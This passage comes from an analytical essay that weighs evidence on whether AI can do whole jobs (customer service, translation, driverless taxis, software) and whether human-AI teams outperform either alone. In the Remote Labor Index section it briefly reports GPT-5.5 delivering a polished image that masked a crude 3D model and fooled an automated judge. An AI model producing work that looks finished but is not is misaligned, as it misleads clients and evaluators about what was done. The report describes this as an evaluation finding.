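Klarna reversed course only partly. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, it wanted customers always to be able to talk to a person, and it was trying out remote workers who could log in much as Uber drivers do. It hoped these workers would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" it was outsourcing to. The AI kept handling two-thirds of enquiries. Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* quotes the company as calling the plan "not a step back from automation". In July 2026, CX Today described much the same arrangement, with AI handling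 routine contacts and people handling complex or sensitive ones.

Klarna's own figures look good for AI. CX Dive reports that response times had improved by 82% since the AI assistant's launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* says that by early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

None of these figures compares AI and people on the same enquiries, and the AI seems to have had the easier ones. If two-thirds of enquiries are worth 850 agents, the remaining third should need about 425. Klarna was still outsourcing to a few thousand. Even if that means only 2,000, the average enquiry that reached a person took nearly five times as much work. (The figures come from different years and some agents may have had other duties, so this is a rough estimate.)

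Many customers would also rather talk to a person. Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All In on AI* cites a study in which more than four in five people would wait for a human rather than get immediate help from a bot. In a Gartner survey, about two-thirds preferred that companies not use AI for customer service. These surveys are from 2025 or earlier, and they measure what people want rather than whether AI or human agents solve more of their problems. A company could test this by randomly assigning enquiries to AI or human agents and asking customers a week later whether the problem was solved.

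AI has not reached weak AGI in customer service as a whole on either reading, since Klarna still needs people for the difficult cases. But many call centres employ first-line agents who answer routine questions and pass everything else on. That is a real job with few tasks, and AI may well have reached weak AGI in it on the practical reading. Siemiatkowski's admission is evidence against this, although it concerns the AI of 2025.

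### Legal support and coaching

Some people make a living from one part of legal work. In large lawsuits, law firms hire reviewers to read thousands of documents and mark the ones that are relevant or confidential. A senior lawyer can re-read a sample and count the mistakes, which makes it easy to compare AI with human reviewers.

The firm would check a sample of the human reviewers' work anyway, so on the practical reading, needing checks should disqualify the AI only if it needs more of them than the reviewers do. For document review, AI plausibly passes on both readings, but only a direct comparison with ordinary reviewers could establish that.

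A paralegal's job is much broader and can include tracking deadlines, collecting papers from clients, arranging for witnesses to appear and drafting documents. An AI that drafts as well as an expensive attorney could still be poor at getting a reluctant witness to return a call. Invented facts are also a serious problem, because one made-up precedent can discredit an otherwise excellent brief. No one has shown that AI can do the whole of a paralegal's or a lawyer's job on either reading.

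The evidence for coaching is weaker still. GPT-4 gave good advice on difficult emotional situations, but that is only one of a coach's tasks, and the study compared it with ordinary people. AMIE's simulated follow-up consultations suggest that AI can adapt its advice as circumstances change, but they covered only a few days, while a coach may work with the same client for a year.

Getting clients to follow the plan is probably a bottleneck task, because good advice does little for clients who ignore it. People are often embarrassed to tell a coach that they haven't done the exercises, and an app is much easier to ignore. An AI could therefore be worse at this than a human coach, even if it remembered every earlier session.

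Coaching that consists of separate practice sessions is a better candidate. Someone preparing for a job interview or practising conversation in a foreign language needs a patient partner and useful corrections. People already sell such sessions, so this kind of coaching counts as a job, and an AI could plausibly do it well enough to meet the practical reading. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning learners to AI or human partners and comparing their test scores after a few months. Executive coaching and other long-term work remain unproven on both readings.

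### Driverless taxis

Weak AGI doesn't require a language model or an intellectually challenging job, so driving a taxi counts. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities without human drivers.

AGI Society lists Waymo's comparisons of its crash rates with human benchmarks among the longer-standing evidence on what AI can do outside text. Waymo's researchers have reported far fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from actual driving.

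However, this isn't quite the comparison that weak AGI requires. The human benchmark covers drivers in general, including drunk drivers and teenagers who have just passed their test. Professional taxi drivers have much more practice, though they may be more tired. Waymo also produced the comparison itself.

Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are so rare. Suppose people kill $\lambda$ people per mile. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, its chance of going $n$ miles without a death would be $e^{-\lambda n}$. To get that chance below 5%, the fleet has to drive

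$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

miles without killing anybody. American roads have about one death per 80 million miles, so that comes to roughly 240 million miles. Injuries are far more common, and a company can learn about them much sooner.

Taxi drivers also help passengers with suitcases, but a person who couldn't lift heavy luggage might still get the job, so being unable to do this shouldn't rule out an AI. Nor should being unable to clean the car, since a taxi company can hire cleaners. A more serious objection is that self-driving taxis sometimes need advice from remote staff, while an average taxi driver can deal with a blocked road or a police officer's hand signals without help.

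Driverless taxis therefore fail the strict reading but probably meet the practical one in the areas where they operate. A company already leaves the driving to the machine, which is at least as safe as a human driver. The limited service area doesn't disqualify them, because many human taxi drivers also work in only one city. Driverless taxis are the best candidate for weak AGI, though they can do only one job.

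### Translation

Translating ordinary documents is a promising candidate because the job has few tasks. The translator reads the text, looks up unfamiliar terms, writes the translation and checks it.

Demand for such work has fallen. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million projects that clients posted on the freelance marketplace Upwork in 2025. Translation postings fell by 20%. Huxiu says clients can now do small jobs themselves with ChatGPT or another AI tool, such as translating an ordinary document.

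The fall in translation postings isn't evidence that AI translates better than the average translator. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, so the fall in translation was not unusual. A client who can't read the target language also can't judge the result, and may be happy with a slightly worse translation that costs almost nothing, but the practical reading requires the quality to be at least as good.

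In a fair test, an AI and several professional translators would translate the same documents, and bilingual readers would compare the translations without knowing who produced them. The readers should count serious errors separately, because a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet matters more than many clumsy sentences.

AI may already meet the practical reading of weak AGI for translating business documents in widely spoken languages, but a drop in job postings can't establish that. AI is less likely to meet the strict reading for translators as a whole, because some of them translate novels or certify documents for courts.

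### Tests with whole projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) tests AI on freelance work that somebody has already paid a professional to do. It covers 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human reviewers compare each project's result with the professional's work. They decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

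The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Reports from July 2026, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give a slightly higher figure for Fable. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026), on the Chinese news site Ifeng, says that American export controls had interrupted the run after 218 projects. The reported 16.1% is 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% is 38 out of 240, so the organisers have presumably finished the run since. Anthropic has also released two newer versions of Fable, which can probably do more.

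An AI wouldn't need 100% to equal the average freelancer. Suppose a second, equally good freelancer did every project again. This person would win a share $w$ of the comparisons, lose the same share, and tie the remaining $t$. Since $2w + t = 1$, the second freelancer's automation rate would be

$$w + t = \frac{1 + t}{2},$$

which is at least 50%. Fable's 15.8% is far below that, so it clearly wasn't equal to the professionals across the whole range of work.

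AI could still do a few jobs well despite the overall rate. Scale AI found that earlier models succeeded mostly at creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos, making advertisements, writing reports and retrieving data. AI might already be as good as a freelancer who does only one of these. A separate score for each kind of work would show this better than the average.

Some of the failures are easy to miss. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have thought the work was good. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge often missed such failures, and put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human reviewers put it at 6.25%. An employer who used AI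 both to do the work and to check it could miss them too.

Even a high score on the RLI wouldn't prove that AI could do a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the RLI and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. A real client may not know what they want until they see the first draft. The RLI also leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring, so it can't show whether AI has reached weak AGI in those two occupations, where it seems most plausible.

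The other tests of long or varied work have weaker human comparisons, or none.

| Test | Reported result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | A professional's finished work for each project |
| TheAgentCompany | About 30% (2025) | No measured score; people are assumed to be able to do the tasks |
| Vending-Bench | Every model had runs that failed badly (2025) | One person |
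| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | None reported with the score |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | None reported with the score |

TheAgentCompany simulates a software company and has 175 tasks, some of which require messaging simulated colleagues. Margondai and colleagues set the human level at 100% because the benchmark's designers meant the tasks to be routine for people. This is reasonable, but real employees would probably fail some of the tasks. The 30% score comes from models that are now very old.

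In Vending-Bench, an AI runs a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Margondai and colleagues report that every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of mistakes and never recovered. Running out of working memory didn't explain these failures. Average profit can hide them, but a shop owner who left the AI unsupervised would notice when it stopped ordering stock.

Scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, can quickly become outdated. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported that the best system passed 24% of tasks in June 2026 and that most systems passed none in the hardest tier. The leading system's mean score, which includes partial credit, was 42.8%. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI's figure is a pass rate or a mean score. Either way, a score without a human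 baseline can't show whether AI beats the average expert.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of tasks. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 tasks from the O*NET database. AI tended to improve across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This supports the hope that AI will soon be able to do the last tasks in a job once it can do the others. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it leaves out many of the tasks most likely to hold AI back.

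### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI can keep working, and AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes.

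To find the horizon, METR gives the AI many tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The longest time horizon had reached about 17 hours by spring 2026, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the test had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When an AI succeeds at nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

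METR has since extended the test and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Before the update, Mollick had mentioned other studies that suggested 17 weeks or more. The estimates differ this much because they depend on the tasks and the method.

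*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the same pattern in METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

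### Why 50% success isn't enough for a job

An employee who failed half of all assignments would not keep most jobs. An AI that did week-long projects one after another and completed half of them would fail at 23 over 46 working weeks, and somebody would have to find out which ones. That rules out the practical reading, which assumes that nobody has to check the work.

The length of task AI can do falls sharply when the required success rate goes up. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Putting both into the formula gives $\beta \approx 0.81$. The 99% horizon would then be

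$$h_{99} = h \cdot 99^{-1/\beta} \approx 29 \text{ seconds}.$$

For an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same $\beta$, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours and the 99% horizon about nine minutes. These 99% figures are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves could double its estimates of recent models' 80% horizons.

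Failures are concentrated in certain tasks, which makes the problem less serious than it sounds. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were which could sensibly give the AI only the reliable third, but the AI would then be doing only part of the job.

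METR's figure also doesn't compare AI's success rate with a person's, because the human times come from successful attempts and people fail at some of the tasks too. The time horizon can't show whether AI is better or worse than the average expert, even in software. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, although company bosses have changed their strategies partly because of what they expect AI to replace.

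METR gives three more reasons why a long horizon doesn't mean AI can do a job. Its human testers know little about the project beforehand, so they are more like new freelancers than experienced staff. The tasks mostly concern software, machine learning and computer security. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs require dealing with people and have no automatic score.

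### Routine software development

These tests are most relevant to software, where AI's results are excellent. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The exact score is less impressive if the model memorised some of the solutions, but a model that can fix nearly all of these problems is clearly a capable programmer.

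Code can pass every automatic test and still be difficult for the next programmer to understand or change. METR found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

AI is also weaker at deciding what is worth building. In one part of METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Designing such tests is harder than most programming jobs, so this result is stronger evidence about senior researchers than about junior developers.

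With guidance, AI can already do very large projects. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra turned Zork, a 1977 text adventure game, into a 3D game. Mollick says work like this would have taken people weeks. But he chose the project, and he knew the original well enough to see where the AI had gone wrong. A programmer who always needed a client like that would still be very useful, but couldn't be left in charge of a product.

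On the strict reading, AI has not reached weak AGI in routine software development, because even junior developers have to ask what unclear requests mean and notice when a request is a bad idea. On the practical reading, it has probably reached weak AGI for freelancers who fix well-described bugs in projects with good automated tests. It hasn't for the ordinary company developer, who spends much of the week finding out what colleagues want.

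## Co-intelligence: people and AI together against either alone

Most people who use AI at work still do the job themselves and get the AI to help. Co-intelligence is Mollick's tier for this arrangement. The other three tiers compare a machine with a person, but this one compares a person and an AI working together with each working alone, so it takes three measurements instead of two.

### Augmentation and synergy

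Let $P_H$ be a person's performance on a task without AI, $P_{AI}$ the AI's performance without the person, and $P_{H+AI}$ their performance together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse:

$$\text{augmentation:}\quad P_{H+AI} > P_H$$

$$\text{synergy:}\quad P_{H+AI} > \max(P_H, P_{AI}).$$

Suppose an accountant finds 70% of the errors in a set of books, an AI finds 90%, and the two together find 80%. This is augmentation, because the accountant does better with the AI than alone. It isn't synergy, because the two together do worse than the AI alone, so a client who only wants the errors found should use just the AI.

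Mollick defines co-intelligence as synergy, with people and AI together exceeding "the best performance of either alone." His supporting remark, that there are very few demanding jobs in which AI can't be of some use, is a much weaker claim. It doesn't require augmentation across the whole job. An AI that helps with one of a lawyer's 20 tasks is of some use, even if it makes the lawyer worse at another. AI could therefore be of some use in almost every job even if synergy were rare.

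When Mollick defined co-intelligence, he noted in One Useful Thing that human judgement seemed to make AI's decisions worse in areas such as diagnosing complex diseases. This fits his definition only because he wrote that people with AI "often" exceed the best of either.

The difference between augmentation and synergy depends on how good the AI is. If the AI is worse than the person, $\max(P_H, P_{AI})$ is just $P_H$, so the two are the same. Once the AI is better than the person, each further improvement raises the performance required for synergy but not for augmentation. Synergy found with a weak AI may therefore not hold with its successors.

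Augmentation is still the right measure when an AI can't work alone for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Otherwise, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams usually assume that the team beats both members. If it didn't, the better member could do the work alone.

### What happens on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured all three kinds of performance. Some of the experiments scored accuracy and others scored quality or error, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' $g$:

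$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of two groups, $s$ is the typical spread of scores within a group (the pooled standard deviation), and $N$ is the total number of participants. The first factor is a small correction for small samples, where the uncorrected figure tends to be too large. A $g$ of 0.5 means the first group scored half a standard deviation higher on average.

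On average, people with AI did better than people without it ($g = 0.64$), an effect called augmentation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But there was no synergy on average, because the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger ($g = -0.54$).

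Two tasks from a single study illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time at both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This skill matters a lot because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed. By a rough calculation, if the person's mistakes and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird teams came close to that limit. On the hotel reviews, the person and the AI would disagree nearly half the time, and the teams must have picked the right answer in about six of every ten disagreements, compared with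 about seven if they had always sided with the AI.

Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was negative for decisions between fixed options ($g = -0.27$) and positive for creating something, such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$), although the positive result could be due to chance. This gave some reason to hope that generative AI would do better than the mostly older systems in the analysis.

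The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have now studied generative AI specifically. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers, so that the analysis can update itself as new work appears. The October 2026 results are similar to their earlier results, though almost none of the studies are the same.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
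|---|---|---|
| Augmentation ($g$) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Effects measured | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Synergy ($g$) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Effects measured | 370 | 171 |

The table is fairly strong evidence that generative AI hasn't produced synergy on average in the tasks researchers have chosen to study. It isn't evidence that synergy has got worse, because the confidence intervals overlap.

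Fewer than one in ten of the effects in the update came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of the literature on working with AI, though it has grown enormously, can't be used to test the claim in Mollick's definition. The 54 experiments that can be used may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Augmentation and synergy were both higher in studies where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the evidence on synergy is weak ($p = 0.031$). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and they averaged $g = 0.22$, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

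### How far to trust the averages

An average of −0.35 doesn't mean that teams usually do worse than their better member, because the results varied greatly between studies and many teams may have achieved synergy. The meta-analyses are strong evidence against Mollick's definition if "often" in it means "usually", but they don't contradict it if "often" means "in many cases".

The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind the best of late 2026. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, so the true figure may be below 0.53. The researchers found no clear sign of this pattern for synergy. Synergy stayed negative when they left out eight unusual experiments, moving from −0.35 to −0.20.

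Using AI agents to do the analysis adds another source of error, though small checks were reassuring. A model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Both analyses leave out tasks that neither partner can do alone, because there is no solo score to compare with. Working together could matter most on these tasks. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 may be an example, since mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years and Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

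Another objection is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

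Synergy averaged 0.12 when people got feedback and −0.17 when they didn't. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 and −0.31. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and a person who never learns the outcome can't discover that the answer was wrong. Most of these estimates are uncertain, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the difference may have another cause. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that someone who has used the same AI for a year would do as badly as a volunteer who started using it half an hour ago.

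### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known case of missing synergy comes from medicine, where AI alone has repeatedly matched or beaten doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 26 of the physicians were fully trained and 24 were residents, and that each had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored the diagnosis and the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possibility and the next steps.

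The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The two-point difference had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial didn't establish even that physicians do better with GPT-4 than without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Physicians would therefore have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers than by working with it. The transcripts show that everyone with access used it, so the gap wasn't due to physicians ignoring the tool. One possible explanation is that they didn't know how to prompt it. Someone who asks a chatbot one narrow question about a symptom gets much less out of it than someone who pastes in the whole case.

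Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a way of working that avoided this problem. Seventy physicians pasted complete cases into a version of GPT-4 instructed to give its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and comment on where the two differed. One group consulted the AI first, and the other wrote down their own answers before consulting it.

The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. This is clear augmentation, and it suggests that much of the trouble in the earlier trial came from how doctors used GPT-4. But there was still no synergy, since neither group did significantly better or worse than the AI alone, which scored 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its detailed results.

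The AI's opinion may also have been less independent than the second-opinion group thought. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. An AI that has already seen the doctor's diagnosis may repeat the doctor's mistake.

### Trials that didn't test AI alone

Two of the most impressive studies of people working with AI can't show synergy. One is the Boston Consulting Group experiment. GPT-4 helped consultants design a better shoe more quickly, which is augmentation, but made them worse at choosing between brands. The experiment didn't test GPT-4 alone, which might have written a better plan for the shoe than the consultants did with its help, or a much worse one.

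The other is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In half of the cases, radiologists read the mammograms with AI support. In the other half, two radiologists read each one without AI, which is the normal procedure in Sweden. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the results:

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
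| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group found more cancers without more false alarms, and with 44% less reading for the radiologists. The difference in cancers that appeared between screenings could be chance, but it at least suggests that the AI wasn't missing dangerous cancers while finding harmless ones. (The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.)

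This is unusually good evidence of augmentation because it comes from real patients in a very large randomised trial. The AI also saved work while improving the results. But nobody tested how well the AI would have read the mammograms alone. It might have missed cancers that a radiologist caught, or the radiologists might have overruled it when it was right. A screening service that isn't willing to let AI read alone can decide whether to adopt it without knowing this, but we would need to know it to judge whether the result meets Mollick's definition.

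Augmentation can also grow without anybody doing better. If $P_H$ falls because people get out of practice, the gap between $P_{H+AI}$ and $P_H$ widens even if $P_{H+AI}$ stays the same. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez describes, doctors found growths that may become cancer in 28.4% of examinations before AI became part of their routine, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop, but any long-term study of augmentation should measure what people could do before they had the AI.

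### Teams that beat both members

People and AI together sometimes do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people played a game in which they decided how much stock to order for a shop. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. Each person managed three products, with a different kind of help for each. The scores are profits on a standardised scale.

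| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| An AI that sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| A person who sees the AI's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |
| An AI that gets occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with the AI's advice earned about 10% more than the AI alone or people without it, whichever did better. They mostly helped by noticing things the AI had missed. In one version of the game, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as stock on its way, and the AI sometimes followed the formula, but the players realised they needed to order more.

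An average like this can be misleading, though. Suppose one manager would score 40 alone, another would score 80, and the AI would score 60. The managers' average is 60, the same as the AI's score. If the weaker manager copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 60 and 80, and their average rises to 70. That beats both the managers' original average and the AI, but neither manager-AI pair outscored its better member. The average rose only because that member made each pair's decisions.

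For person $i$, the stricter measure is

$$CE_i = P_{H+AI}^{(i)} - \max\!\left(P_H^{(i)}, P_{AI}\right),$$

and it is hard to observe because nobody plays the same game both with and without the AI. Baek and colleagues got around this by comparing whole distributions. Take the better of each person's solo score and the AI's score, and suppose that 70% of these fall below some level. If only 30% of people working *with* the AI score below the same level, at least 40% of people must have done better than both. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of players really gained, depending on the product. The average gain for an individual was clearly positive for only one of the three products, so others presumably lost.

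Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found synergy in a larger sample of 667 people, who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even a much weaker model, which got 39% alone, improved people's results by 16 percentage points.

People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Some were consistently better at working with AI, and this skill only partly overlapped with being good at the questions. People who had it also tended to be good at working out what the AI knew and what it needed to be told. Differences in this skill might explain some of the disagreement between studies, because a sample with little of it could easily fail to achieve synergy with the same AI.

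Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which people saw the AI's advice but couldn't reply to it. These teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation seems to help, perhaps because a person who asks a follow-up question can expose a mistake. But the two experiments used different people, questions and AI systems, so the difference in results may not be due to conversation.

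Combining a person's answers with an AI's, without any conversation between them, gains very little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini questions on subjects ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. They then used the person's answer where the AI was unsure and the AI's answer elsewhere. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination was right 69.3% of the time.

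People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right on only about 78%. The AI's confidence did little to identify those questions, because it was often just as confident when it was wrong. Experts would presumably have been right more often where the AI was wrong, but the experiment used a small model that is now far from the best, and a better one would leave fewer mistakes for anyone to correct.

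### The "no free lunch" theorem

No rule that trusts whichever partner reports being surer is safe in general, even if both partners are perfectly honest about their uncertainty. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a disease. Each partner gives a probability, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a final answer. Both partners are *calibrated*, which means that among all the patients to whom a partner gives a 90% chance of being ill, 90% are ill. A very modest requirement for the rule is that it is never less accurate than the *worse* partner, whatever the patients are like. Peng and colleagues proved that the only rules that meet this requirement always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain.

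A small example shows how a sensible rule can fail. A doctor and an AI assess 15 patients.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each gave ten patients a 90% chance of being ill, and nine of them were. Each gave another five patients a 20% chance, and one of them was ill. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each makes two mistakes.

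If the partners follow whoever is surer, or average their estimates, they do worse than either would alone. An estimate of 90% is further from 50% than an estimate of 20%, so following the surer partner means calling both disputed patients ill when both are healthy. With the patient in the last row, whom everybody missed, that makes three mistakes. Averaging gives 55% for each disputed patient and leads to the same three mistakes.

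The doctor's 90% estimate is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but not for those about whom the AI disagrees. Neither partner's record alone reveals this. Someone who had tracked past disagreements could do better here by treating disputed patients as healthy, which leaves only one mistake. But that rule would do badly at a hospital where disputed patients usually turned out to be ill.

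The theorem shows that no fixed rule can guarantee success from the two probabilities alone, not that teams usually fail. Real partners can also exchange reasons, split up a task or learn from results, none of which the theorem covers. According to Peng and colleagues, other methods of combining judgements can succeed if the partners' mistakes are independent, or if somebody has learned from past cases when to trust whom. The second condition fits Berger and colleagues' finding about feedback, since a person who never sees the right answers can't learn when to trust whom. The first is a reason to worry about an AI that reads the doctor's diagnosis before giving its own, because their mistakes will then tend to coincide.

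The exception for certainty suggests a safe way for people and AI to work together. One partner makes all the decisions, and the other corrects only obvious mistakes. This can't make the decisions worse as long as the mistakes really are obvious, but it gives up most of the possible gain.

### From chatbots to agents

Nearly all this evidence concerns a person who reads an AI's output and then decides. Mollick defined co-intelligence in the same setting in 2024, when an AI was a chatbot that answered one message at a time. Even then, he wrote that he didn't know how long co-intelligence would dominate over agents working independently.

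By June 2026, he thought the change had come. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, published on One Useful Thing, he announced his second book on AI and described the first, *Co-Intelligence*, as being about a time when "Humans were at the center, chatbots were your helpers." He dated the first real coding agents to late 2025. The new book is about working with an AI that is sometimes better than its user, and he still sees a lot of room for people.

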